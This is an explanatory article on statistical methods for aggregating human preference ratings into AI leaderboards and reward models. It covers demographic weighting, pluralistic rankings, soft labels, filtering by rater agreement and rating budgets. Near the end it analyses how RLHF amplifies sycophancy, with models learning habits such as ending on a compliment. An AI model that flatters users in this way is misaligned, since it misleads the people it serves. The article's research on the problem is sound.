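To get a score for the whole population, Petrova and colleagues average each model's adjustments using census shares. Suppose two models have the same baseline and only one has age adjustments, of +0.3 for people under 35, 0 for those aged 35 to 54 and −0.3 for those 55 and over. That model wins 59% of decisive votes in the youngest group and 41% in the oldest. If the three groups make up 25%, 35% and 40% of the population, its average adjustment gives it 49% of decisive votes.

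### Which rankings moved

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Scores were close below the second-placed DeepSeek model, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among older people in both countries.

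Some of this movement is noise. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so an average model appeared in about 130 to 190 of them. A rating based on one group's data would therefore have a standard error of at least 25 Elo points, enough to move a model several places where scores are close. But the groups were similar in size on all three axes, so noise should have affected them about equally, and the extra movement between age groups is probably real. The difference between politics and ethnicity is less convincing, because in the first release, ethnic groups disagreed with each other more than political groups did.

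The two accounts also differ in emphasis. Prolific said in its first release that group differences were not large enough to fundamentally alter the top of the ranking, while Petrova and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is insufficient. Both positions are defensible, because the overall winner was clear but a model a few places below it could be one age group's favourite and another's tenth choice.

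### What the weights can't correct

HUMAINE's model assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics simply add up, so it can use census shares for each trait separately, without knowing how many people have each combination. But the model misses any preference that appears only among people with a particular combination of traits.

Petrova and colleagues checked this using tie rates. Combinations of traits explained between 7% and 50% of the variation between cells, depending on the country and the pair of traits. The largest deviation from the additive pattern was 2 percentage points in the US and 8.5 in the UK. But some of the UK cells were small. Only 26 observations came from Black supporters of Reform UK, and a tie rate of 10% in a sample that size has a standard error of about 6 points. Modelling all three traits together would have left 47% of cells with fewer than 100 observations,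 so the researchers kept the simpler model.

Traits outside the model are a more serious problem. HUMAINE doesn't adjust for gender, education or income. Post-stratification works only if the people sampled in each cell have the same average preferences as everyone else in that cell. A 60-year-old who signs up for paid online studies may be more comfortable with computers than most 60-year-olds, and weighting by age can't correct for that. In the example of X and Y, suppose half of the voters in every age group are developers. Age weights would then leave X at 55%, although only 43% of the population prefers it.

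The target population is also a choice. HUMAINE uses the census, but *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey of people who already use AI, argues that general-population weights would add bias to such a sample. Because AI use rises with education and falls with age, it weights respondents to match AI users instead. Weighting HUMAINE the same way would give younger people more influence and would probably help Magistral Medium.

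A leaderboard could also represent messages instead of people. Developers are 10% of people in the example, but if each sends six times as many messages as anyone else, they send 40% of all messages. X beats Y whenever developers make up more than a third of the target, so here X wins, 52% of the time. Caoui makes a related choice when estimating how much consumers benefit from better models, reweighting Arena's prompts to match the mix of topics on ChatGPT. This corrects for what Arena's users ask, but the judgments still come from the same users.

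Any target based on current use also needs regular updating. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people with typically feminine names accounted for a growing share of ChatGPT's use in the first quarter, after reaching rough parity the year before.

Khalaf and colleagues look for a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities for choosing each model, that does as well as possible under the least favourable mix of groups. This avoids committing to one set of weights. Always choosing X gives a win rate of 40% against Y among non-developers, and always choosing Y gives 30% against X among developers. Choosing X two-thirds of the time and Y otherwise gives at least 43.3% in either group, whichever model is the opponent.

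On Arena's data, a standard lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust version spread its choices over four models and raised the win rate in the worst-served language group, while lowering it modestly in the best-served ones. It did the same for ethnic groups in HUMAINE. An analyst still has to decide which groups to protect, and the method can't protect a group that the data doesn't identify.

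### Two populations with identical results

Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, raise a deeper objection. Even with a perfectly representative sample, they argue, one quality score per model can't describe people who want fundamentally different things. Their example has six models, *a* to *f*, and two possible populations:

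| Population | Share of users | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | *a b c d e f* |
| 1 | 40% | *f e d c b a* |
| 2 | 10% each | *abcfde*, *cbdfea*, *cdafbe*, *aebfdc*, *bedfac*, *adefcb*, *adefbc*, *bcefad*, *bcefda*, *acdfeb* |

In both populations, each model beats every model later in the alphabet 60% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives the same ranking, from *a* to *f*, for both. If people try the top three models and keep the one they like best, everyone in Population 2 ends up with their favourite, but 40% of people in Population 1 have only their three least favourite models to choose from.

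Changing the weights in Population 1 doesn't solve this. The ranking runs from *a* to *f* as long as the first bloc has more than half of the weight, and reverses once it has less than half. Either way, one bloc's favourites fill the top places. A ranking that starts with *a* and *f* would serve both blocs.

Haghtalab and colleagues turn this idea into a requirement called local stability. For a set $W_k$ of *k* top models, no model outside the set may be the preferred choice of too many people:

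$$\max_{x \notin W_k} P(\text{a user prefers } x \text{ to every model in } W_k) \le \frac{1}{k}$$

A ranking is locally stable if this holds for its top one, top two, top three and so on. In Population 1, 40% of users prefer *f* to everything above it. That is within the 50% limit for the top two but over the 33% limit for the top three. Moving *f* to second place makes the ranking locally stable. Any model can be ranked first, because the limit for a single model is 100%.

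To build such a ranking, a site has to learn which preferences occur together in the same person. One of the paper's algorithms builds the ranking one model at a time. In each round, it samples users who are poorly served by the models already chosen, collects their comparisons of more models, and adds a model that leaves few of them dissatisfied. A large minority's favourite therefore ranks near the top, after the models that satisfy the majority.

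### The tests on Arena data

The researchers couldn't run their algorithms on Arena's existing votes, because the algorithms have to choose which models each user compares. Instead, they simulated users' preferences among Arena's top 20 models. They divided the simulated users among the 20 largest prompt categories, gave each category a central ranking fitted to its real votes, and let individuals deviate from it by varying amounts.

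The Bradley-Terry ranking violated local stability for the top four and top five models when individuals deviated little, only for the top five when they deviated moderately, and never when they deviated a lot. The paper's two ranking algorithms satisfied local stability in every case.

These violations look mild. The model that the Bradley-Terry top five left out was most likely the March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led two categories that together held 30% of the simulated users. That share is above the limits for four and five models (25% and 20%) but below the limit for three. The preview ranked sixth, but a later version of the same model ranked first, so the users supposedly shut out would have found a later version of their favourite at the top of the list. One of the new algorithms repaired the ranking by putting the preview second. Local stability counts near-copies as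 separate models, so it can be violated even when the minority would get nearly the same model.

The simulation also treats categories of prompts as kinds of people. A real person may ask for both code and poems, so the simulated users probably disagree more consistently than real ones do.

The paper's proven bound is too loose to settle the matter. For a single set of *k* models, it limits the dissatisfied share to roughly 16/*k*, which is below 100% only when *k* is above 16. For a full ranking, the best version of the bound is about four times looser, so it guarantees nothing for a list of 20 models.

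The algorithms also need a lot of data. In one run, an algorithm asked its median user for 24 comparisons. The more efficient one needed a median of 5 comparisons per user and a maximum of 45, from 74,150 users. In the Arena data that Caoui used for June to August 2024, users averaged only about two battles each.

### The case for a single ranking

Many decisions require a single choice. A hospital buying one chatbot for all its staff, for example, can't give each person their favourite. Unlike local stability, an average over a clearly defined population helps it decide which model should come first, provided the hospital cares about that population.

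A single ranking also uses every vote. Separate rankings for each group each use fewer votes, so chance has more effect on which model comes first, and a company can advertise whichever ranking its model happens to top. If groups mostly agree about the best model, as they did about Gemini 2.5 Pro, splitting the data adds noise and does little to change which models rank highest.

An unrepresentative pool of voters can still suit some readers. Caoui points out that Arena's users are probably heavy users of AI who account for a meaningful share of real consumption. Someone choosing a coding assistant may care more about developers' opinions than the average adult's. For that reader, X's 70% among developers is the relevant number, and weighting the votes to match the census would hide it.

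A single ranking is therefore strongest when its publishers state which population it represents and show where large groups disagree with it. Arena already publishes separate leaderboards for several languages. It could do the same for occupations if it asked voters what they do, though some would decline to answer and others might lie.

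## Training reward models on items with different numbers of labels

A leaderboard can publish separate rankings for different groups, but a standard reward model gives each response one score for everyone. Its training data may include one label for one pair of responses and ten for another, so developers have to decide what the model should learn from each pair and how much each pair should count.

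For a prompt *x* with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the penalty that Lambert derives from the Bradley-Terry model, known as the loss, is

$$-\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)$$

where *r* is the network's reward. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)), so each comparison pushes the two rewards apart in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the rejected response. The push is 0.5 when the rewards are equal and 0.12 when the gap is 2, and it never reaches zero. If the network could score one pair without affecting any other, a single label would drive the gap to infinity, just as an undefeated item gets an infinite strength. In practice the same network has to score all the other pairs too.

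### Why one comparison per pair can be enough

Suppose 10,000 pairs have one label each, and in every pair exactly one response cites a source. If raters choose that response 70% of the time, the reward model learns that a citation adds ln(7/3), or about 0.85, to the reward, with a standard error of about 0.02. The estimate is this precise because all 10,000 labels are evidence about the same feature. Pooling doesn't help with features that appear in only one pair. If a response contains a mistake found nowhere else in the data, its one label is weak evidence of how much that mistake matters.

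In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) worked out when this kind of pooling succeeds. A single comparison can't determine a separate strength for each response, so they instead model strength as a function of the text's embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text.

Some of the conditions concern the raters. Every response has a fixed true reward, each rater adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total, and the difference between the two biases follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. Other conditions concern the network. The embedding has to contain everything that affects the reward, the reward has to change smoothly with the embedding, and few comparisons can be nearly certain in advance. The network's size and weights must stay within limits, and training must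 come close to the best possible fit. The predicted preferences then approach the true ones as the number of comparisons *n* grows. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the error shrinks as

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta + d}}$$

where *β* measures how smooth the reward is, *α* how rare lopsided comparisons are, and *d* is the number of dimensions in the embedding.

With *β* = 2, *α* = 1 and ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about 11 times as many comparisons. Real embeddings often have more than 1,000 dimensions, and at 1,000 the multiple is a 76-digit number. The theorem proves that sparse comparisons can work in principle, but it can't explain why 40,000 are often enough. Presumably people's preferences depend on far fewer features than an embedding can hold.

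Sun and colleagues also ran more than 12,000 experiments. Existing reward models stood in for raters and labelled 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons of responses from six language models, with error rates from 5% to 38%. Each newly trained reward model then picked the best of 500 responses to a test prompt, and the stand-in rater scored that response.

Bradley-Terry training did best when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. With noisier labels, it did worse than an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response won its comparison without considering the opponent. Judging by how often its labelers disagreed, InstructGPT's labels would fall in the noisier range. Comparing responses to different prompts also produced better reward models than comparing two responses to the same prompt, mainly because two random answers to one prompt tend to be similar in quality. Human raters might struggle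 to compare responses across prompts, since it is hard to say whether a good poem is better than a good answer about taxes.

The simulated raters shared one underlying reward, and every pair had exactly one label. The experiments support collecting one label per pair when people broadly want the same things, but they didn't include data with uneven label counts.

### Turning several votes into one target

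If *k* of *n* raters prefer the first response in a pair, a developer can train on a soft label *q*, a target between 0 and 1, with the loss

$$-q \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

where Δ is now the first response's reward minus the second's. For a pair considered alone, this loss is lowest when Δ = ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). The usual choices for *q* are the majority verdict, the raw share *k*/*n*, and the smoothed share (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which amounts to a Beta prior with one imaginary vote on each side. Developers can also skip the aggregation and add one ordinary loss term per vote. The choices treat a pair with 1 vote out of 1 and a pair with 9 out of 10 very differently:

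| Method | Target, 1 of 1 | Implied gap | Target, 9 of 10 | Implied gap | Loss terms for the two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | infinite | 1 | infinite | 1 and 1 |
| Raw share | 1 | infinite | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 and 1 |
| Smoothed share | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.61 | 1 and 1 |
| One term per vote | 1 | infinite | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 and 10 |

Smoothing looks like the most sensible choice here, because only the smoothed share gives the better-supported pair the larger gap. For a score that rests on one pair's votes alone, it is. But a reward model already pools its evidence across pairs, so smoothing each pair separately shrinks the preferences a second time. Consider a large number of similar pairs in which 60% of people prefer the first response. A network that can't tell the pairs apart learns their average target:

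| Method | 1 label per pair | 3 labels | 9 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Raw share, or one term per vote | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Smoothed share | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The correct reward gap is 0.41, but smoothing single labels gives 0.13, and majority votes over nine labels give 1.01. Collecting more pairs corrects neither error. When label counts are uneven, both methods also teach the network stronger preferences on topics that attract more labels, even if people feel equally strongly about every topic. Treating a single label as certain is harmless on average, because labels in the opposite direction offset it.

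That balance depends on the network not memorising individual labels. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt. When the developers shuffled all these comparisons together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. They then processed each prompt's comparisons in one step and divided the loss by the number of comparisons, so that a prompt with nine ranked responses counted no more than one with four.

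Unless each pair's loss is divided by its number of votes, pairs with many votes can dominate training. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs with one vote each and 10 pairs with 100 votes each. If each vote adds one term to the loss, those 10 pairs supply half of the terms. When the model still assigns both responses the same reward, a pair that splits 75 to 25 produces a gradient of magnitude 25 on the reward difference, as much as 50 single-vote pairs combined.

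This weighting would be the most precise if the network could represent every pair's true preference exactly. Usually each pair has quirks that the network misses, and more votes on one pair measure its quirks more accurately without helping on other pairs. The weighting formula for busy raters applies here too, with *t* as the typical size of a pair's quirks. If *t* is 15 percentage points, a 100-vote pair with fairly evenly divided opinion should get about 10 times the weight of a single-vote pair.

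### What existing datasets keep and discard

Upvotes supply huge numbers of judgments, but with extremely uneven counts. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used answers from the question site Stack Exchange to prepare reward models before training them on smaller sets of human comparisons. They scored each answer by

$$\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$$

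rounded to the nearest whole number, with an extra point if the person who asked the question had accepted the answer. Answers with negative totals scored −1. An answer with 1 upvote scores 1, one with 3 scores 2, and one with 100 scores 7. Answers with 100 and 120 upvotes tie, so they provide no comparison. An answer with 3 upvotes still beats one with 1, although a difference of two votes could easily be luck.

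The Stanford Human Preferences dataset has about 385,000 comparisons of Reddit comments. An older comment has had more time to be seen and collect votes, so the dataset includes a pair only if the newer comment has the higher score. This discards every pair in which the older comment scored higher, including those where it was better. The documentation suggests training on pairs in which one comment has at least twice the other's score, and limiting the number of pairs per post because a few posts supply so many.

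A rule based on the ratio of two comments' scores ignores the number of votes, so it keeps a pair with scores of 4 and 2 as well as a pair with scores of 400 and 200. If two comments were equally popular and each vote were independent, six votes would split 4 to 2 or more unevenly about 69% of the time, while 600 votes would almost never split as unevenly as 400 to 200. A rule based on the standard error of the difference would keep only the pair with scores of 400 and 200.

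Paid annotation projects can plan for several raters. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 (2024), at least three people graded each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities, and up to two more joined when the first three disagreed strongly. The developers averaged the three closest sets of grades and rounded the result. If five people give a response 4, 4, 3, 1 and 0 for helpfulness, it scores 4, although the average of all five grades is 2.4. This rule makes labels more consistent by removing dissenters' grades, whether the dissenters were careless or wanted something else.

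A follow-up, HelpSteer2-Preference, asked raters how much better one response was, from slightly to much better. It again averaged the three closest judgments and dropped pairs where those three differed by more than two points. It then multiplied each pair's loss by the average strength, so a strong preference counted up to three times as much as a slight one. HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) used the same kind of aggregation for more than 40,000 comparisons.

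Majority voting can hide a lot of disagreement. Dong and colleagues studied the five most active raters in Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of judgments comparing summaries of posts. At least one rater disagreed with the others on 49% of pairs, and at least 30% of them disagreed with the majority on 27% of pairs. Each rater agreed with the majority label on 81% to 87% of pairs, so training on these labels would misstate every rater's view on at least an eighth of pairs.

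### Tests of soft labels and filters

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) reviews earlier work on whether to merge repeated labels. Wei and colleagues (2023) found that treating them as separate examples worked better than merging them when disagreement was common. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that separate labels beat majority votes when the statistical model was correct, but that majority voting was more robust when the model was wrong. This gives some support to using majority labels for reward models, since the Bradley-Terry formula is only an approximation.

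Single labels can also teach a model to predict how divided people are. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to state the probability that people would prefer response B. Each pair had one label *y*, either 0 or 1, and the training reward for a stated probability *p* was 1 − (*p* − *y*)². If 70% of people prefer B, stating 0.7 earns an average reward of 0.79 and stating 1 earns 0.70, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true share.

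They compared two ways of spending 50,000 labels. One model learned by imitation from 5,000 pairs with ten labels each, using the raw share as the target. The other learned by reinforcement from 50,000 pairs with one label each. The error below is the average squared difference from the vote shares on 1,000 held-out pairs with ten labels each:

| Training data and method | Error, Gemma-2-9B | Error, Qwen-2.5-7B |
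|---|---|---|
| 5,000 pairs × 10 labels, imitation | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| 50,000 pairs × 1 label, squared-error reward | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| 50,000 pairs × 1 label, logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 0.119 |

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of single labels to the greater variety of pairs. But the training method changed along with the data, and Qwen did slightly worse with the logarithmic reward than with imitation. On Gemma, adjusting an untrained judge's confidence with one extra parameter gave an error of 0.084, lower than the error from imitation on ten-label pairs, so imitation may have been a poor way to use those labels. The labels also came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen characters, who may disagree in different ways from real people.

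Filtering by agreement changes what a reward model learns, even when all the raters are careful. Suppose three people judge each pair and a developer keeps only unanimous results. If 60% of people prefer the first response, 28% of pairs survive, and 77% of the survivors favour the first response. Requiring three matching votes cubes the odds that a label favours the first response, which triples the reward gap the model learns. If 90% of people prefer the first response, 73% of pairs survive, so filtering removes close pairs much more often than clear ones. The resulting model may rank responses well but will be overconfident about how many people share each preference.

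Filtering helps most when many labels are bad. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to its initial data brought almost no improvement. But an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 pairs curated by humans and AI beat the best previous open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The curation involved more than counting votes, so this result doesn't show that adding raters per pair would have worked as well.

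Cai and Li propose a filter to detect careless users when each user labels their own conversations and no two people judge the same pair. The two responses in each pair come from a stronger and a weaker language model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's response 70% of the time and careless users choose at random, 14 such choices out of 20 are about five times as likely from an attentive user as from a careless one. Two out of two are only about twice as likely, so the filter provides little evidence about people who rarely vote. It can also misclassify someone who prefers the weaker model's style as careless.

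### Learning how much each pair should count

Instead of choosing weights by rule, developers can learn them from their effect on the trained model. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, do this with a small set of carefully judged pairs, called the target set. Each training pair *i* gets a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its usual loss:

$$\sum_i w_i\, \ell_i(\theta)$$

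One way to set the weights on preference pairs is to train a reward model with equal weights, measure its loss on a target set, and work backward through the training run to calculate how a slightly larger weight on each pair would have changed that loss. The method then raises each weight whose increase would have reduced the loss, lowers the others (never below zero), and repeats the process. To save computation, it can update the weights after each segment of a run instead of at the end.

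The main experiment trained a model with half a billion parameters on 155,577 human preferences from Arena. The target set contained 6,796 pairs on science, maths and coding, judged by qualified people or automatic checks. On another 6,796 such pairs, the loss was 0.6631 with unweighted preferences and 0.5572 with learned weights. Giving every response a 50% chance would produce a loss of 0.693, so the model trained on unweighted preferences had learned very little about technical answers. In a separate comparison, the loss was 0.578 with learned weights and 0.619 with the best method that only discarded unhelpful pairs. When those methods discarded most of the data, the preferences they kept tended to favour longer responses.

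Driss and colleagues also mixed in votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or as adversarial. Learned weights undid the damage from these votes in almost all of the mixtures. In another test, 45,000 human labels alone worked better than a mixture of those labels and 110,000 from Gemini 3 Flash with equal weights, but the mixture did best with learned weights. High-quality pairs also seem to be useful both for setting the weights and for ordinary training. At every budget tested, using 250 of them to set the weights and the rest for ordinary training gave a lower loss than training on all of them.

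The procedure takes a lot of compute, but weights learned with the small model also improved models with up to 7 billion parameters. A simpler version uses 4,609 parameters to predict a pair's weight from the embeddings of its prompt and responses. After training on a mixture with 45,000 human preferences, it produced useful weights for the full set of 155,577.

These weights depend on how much a pair helps on the target set, not directly on how many people labelled it. A developer with uneven counts could add the count as an input to the weighting rule and learn from the data how much a tenth vote should change a pair's weight. The developer would need to recruit the target set's raters carefully, because if 20 contractors judged it, the method would give more weight to everyone else's votes when they match those contractors' tastes.

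### More items or more raters per item

A project that can afford *B* ratings has to choose between many items with few ratings and few items with many. Suppose it wants the average score of one system. If the true quality of responses varies with variance *t*² and individual ratings scatter with variance *s*², then *N* items with *K* ratings each give an average with variance

$$\frac{t^2}{N} + \frac{s^2}{NK} = \frac{K t^2 + s^2}{B}$$

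The second form substitutes *B* = *NK*. The variance rises with *K*, so one rating per item is best. Extra ratings reduce only the rater noise, while extra items reduce both parts. Scores for individual items behave in the opposite way, as this example with 1,000 ratings, *t* = 0.5 and *s* = 1 shows:

| Ratings per item | Items | Standard error of the system's average | Standard error of one item's average |
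|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.035 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 250 | 0.045 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.059 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.161 | 0.10 |

The calculation assumes that new items are free. If preparing an item costs as much as *c* ratings, the best *K* is (*s*/*t*)√*c*. With the same *s* and *t*, the best *K* is two ratings per item when an item costs as much as one rating, and ten when an expert has to write each prompt and an item costs as much as 25 ratings.

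Dorner and Hardt proved a similar result for choosing the more accurate of two classifiers. Judging which of two responses people prefer is a classification task. With a large enough budget, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better classifier. A search over nearly five billion combinations of settings found no exceptions at small budgets.

For example, if single labels match the majority view 84% of the time, a vote among three raters matches it 93% of the time. This increases the expected difference between the two classifiers' measured accuracies by a factor of 1.27. But with a fixed total number of labels, tripling the labels per item cuts the number of items to a third, which makes the noise 1.73 times as large. A reward model that agrees with the majority on 90% of pairs would score only 77% against single labels, but a better model would still tend to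 score higher. The theorem can fail if items are expensive or if the label errors systematically favour the worse classifier.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the same conclusion from real ratings. Rating a full set of documents once gave more stable system rankings across repeated evaluations than rating half as many documents twice.

Other experiments support collecting many ratings per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated comparisons of two models using response patterns from five datasets on topics such as toxicity and chatbot safety. One model gave answers in the same proportions as people did, and the other's proportions were slightly wrong. For every dataset, at least one measure could detect the difference with 1,000 ratings or fewer, and doing so with the fewest total ratings almost always required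 more than ten per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make comparisons more reproducible within a fixed budget.

These results seem to conflict more than they do because the experiments measure different things. Suppose 60% of people find a comment toxic, and model X predicts 0.6 while model Y predicts 1. Against a single label, X's average absolute error is 0.48 and Y's is 0.40, so the worse model looks better. Against the share among 100 raters, X's error falls to about 0.04 and Y's stays at 0.40. Measures that compare whole distributions therefore need many ratings per item. Squared error avoids this problem, since even with single labels X's average error is 0.24 and Y's is 0.40. In Pandita and colleagues' simulations, *K* also set how many answers each model gave per item,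 so some of the benefit of a high *K* may come from measuring the models better.

The number of raters needed per item rises further if one person rates many items, because that person's habits affect all of those ratings. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on DICES, the set of chatbot safety ratings, and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset.

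A reward model usually learns more from labels on new items than from repeated labels on the same ones. The network averages out label noise across similar pairs, and new prompts cover situations that repeated labels can't. But this advantage weakens as labels get noisier. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added errors to the labels of handwritten digits and found that rechecking old examples became more valuable than adding new ones as the error rate rose. Dorner and Hardt cite Sheng and colleagues (2008), who found that repeated labels helped some decision trees when noise was high, but also Chen and colleagues (2021), who found that single labels on more examples were better for fine-tuning language models with realistic noise.

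For training, it makes sense to spend most of the labelling budget on single labels and a small share on repeat labels to measure noise. For a test set, the right number of labels per item depends on the set's purpose. Single labels are enough to decide which of two reward models is more accurate overall, but checking whether a model recognises a controversial answer requires many raters to label the same answer.

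### A weak preference or a divided population

With soft labels, pairs on which all raters agree get a target of 1, and evenly split pairs get 0.5. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a reward model trained on pooled preferences can't distinguish these two cases, which is too strong a claim for soft labels. But a target near 0.5 can have two very different causes, and averaging can hide the difference however many raters judge the pair.

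Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a direct answer to one with caveats. All 100 might find the answers about equally good and choose the direct one 60% of the time, or 60 might always want directness and 40 always want caveats. The soft label is 0.6 and the reward gap is 0.41 in both cases. But in the first case either answer is fine for everyone, while in the second the direct answer fails 40% of users every time. Sun and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry formula can come from differences between raters or from randomness in the comparisons, so a good fit is not evidence for either explanation.

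A 60 to 40 split can arise because every rater has the same weak preference, choosing the first response 60% of the time, or because raters have fixed tastes that differ. Adding another thousand raters wouldn't distinguish these cases, since both would still split 60 to 40, but asking the same people twice would. A person's two answers would match only 52% of the time if preferences were weak, and always if tastes were fixed. Ratings of preference strength also help. Three raters who slightly prefer the first response (1, 1, 1) and three with strong but conflicting views (3, 3, −3) have the same average, but their individual ratings differ. HelpSteer2-Preference would keep the first response pair and drop the second, which keeps conflicting labels out of training but also means the reward model can't learn that raters disagreed.

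*Distributional Preference Learning* gives each response a range of possible rewards to help find divided opinion in ordinary comparisons. A divisive response will beat some very good responses and lose to some poor ones, which widens its estimated range. Careless voting can produce the same pattern, so a wide range is a reason to look more closely at the raters.

Gârbacea proposes training models that adapt to each user within common safety limits. Dong and colleagues compared eight such methods and found that a separate reward model for each person was a strong baseline. The best method, which also learned from other users, improved on it by up to 6%. But personalisation lowered scores on safety and reasoning tests by as much as 20%. Personalisation also needs enough data from each person. Dong and colleagues tested the methods on new users with 30 to 300 comparisons each, far more than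 the average Arena voter gives.

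## Which model behaviours the aggregation rewards

Reward scores affect users only through training, which moves the language model toward whatever scores high. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this step. If training maximises reward but penalises moving far from the starting model, the ideal result gives each response *y* the probability

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

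where *r* is the reward and *β* measures how hard the training pushes. If answers with some habit, such as ending on a compliment, score Δ higher than other answers, training multiplies the odds of the habit by $e^{\beta\Delta}$. Suppose the habit appears in 20% of answers and adds 0.5 to the reward, which means that raters prefer it 62% of the time. Its share rises to 29% at *β* = 1, 65% at *β* = 4 and 97% at *β* = 10. A mild preference among raters can become something the model does almost every time.

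Some developers instead generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. The size of the score gap may then hardly matter. If every answer with the habit scores even slightly above every answer without it, keeping the best of 16 selects an answer with the habit 97% of the time.

Errors in the scores go through the same process. Better counting can remove errors that come from how developers count ratings, but reweighting the same ratings cannot fix errors that come from what developers ask raters or what raters can see.

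### The winner's curse

If 60% of people like a response, its score has a standard error of 0.28 with three ratings and 0.05 with a hundred. Scores can be too high or too low, but a developer who trains on the highest-scoring responses selects mostly overestimates, an effect known as the winner's curse.

If the prior is right, a raw score *x* is too high, on average, by its distance from the shrunken estimate:

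$$(1-w)(x-m)$$

Here *m* is the prior mean and *w* is the weight on the item's own score. With the earlier prior (mean 0.6, strength 10), the excess is about 31 points for response A (3 of 3 approvals) and 2 points for response B (80 of 100).

Suppose a developer ranks twenty behaviours by their share of positive ratings and trains toward the top one. Ten of them please 60% of people and have 100 ratings each, while the other ten please 50% and have three ratings each. One of the worse behaviours comes first about 84% of the time, usually because all three of its ratings are positive.

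Shrinkage corrects this if the prior is right. The true rates here have a mean of 55% and a standard deviation of 5 points, which corresponds to a prior strength of 98. With that prior, a perfect score from three ratings shrinks to 56%, while a behaviour that pleased 60 of 100 people gets 58%. One of the better behaviours almost always comes first. With a prior strength of 10, a worse behaviour would come first about 28% of the time.

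Research on online experiments, where companies test many changes and keep the winners, describes the same bias. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that the bias grows with sampling variability and that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior. In the simulations in *Valuing Winners* (2026), the bias was largest with small samples and near-ties. When one option was clearly better, the uncorrected estimate often had the smallest squared error, because corrections add noise.

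A reward model pools evidence across responses, so one lucky response does little harm, but its estimate for a habit that appears in few comparisons can still be far off. For a habit with no real advantage, the estimated reward has a standard error of about 0.9 after 5 comparisons and 0.2 after 100. At *β* = 4, an overestimate of one standard error multiplies the habit's odds by about 36 in the first case and 2.2 in the second. *From Lists to Emojis* showed that making less than 1% of the training data favour a format was enough to create a significant bias, probably because the rest of the data contained little evidence about that format either way.

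### What shrinkage costs rare good behaviour

Shrinkage also lowers the reward for good behaviours that are rare. Suppose a model sometimes declines to suggest a drug dose and explains why, and raters prefer this refusal in 4 of 5 comparisons. They also prefer answers with bulleted lists in 7,000 of 10,000. Without shrinkage, the refusal scores 1.39 and the list 0.85. Under a normal prior with variance 1, the list still scores 0.85 but the refusal drops to 0.68, so training pushes harder toward lists.

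That estimate is reasonable given only five comparisons, since four wins out of five could be luck. If the refusal really is that good, the estimate is too low, but more data would correct it. At the same win rate, the refusal would overtake the list after nine comparisons, or after 34 with a prior variance of 0.25. A developer who knows which rare behaviours matter can therefore protect them by collecting just a few dozen extra ratings on each.

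Extra ratings of specialist answers help only if the raters can judge those answers. If most raters can't tell a correct tax calculation from a confident wrong one, a thousand of their votes will measure how the answers sound.

### Everyday prompts and frequent voters

Common prompts have the most influence on the overall ranking because they supply most of the ratings. In November 2025, Arena introduced a separate leaderboard for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of all prompts. Suppose a change to a model raises its win rate by 10 percentage points on those prompts and lowers it by 1 point on all others. Its overall win rate falls by about 0.4 points, so a lab that watches only the main leaderboard would reject the change.

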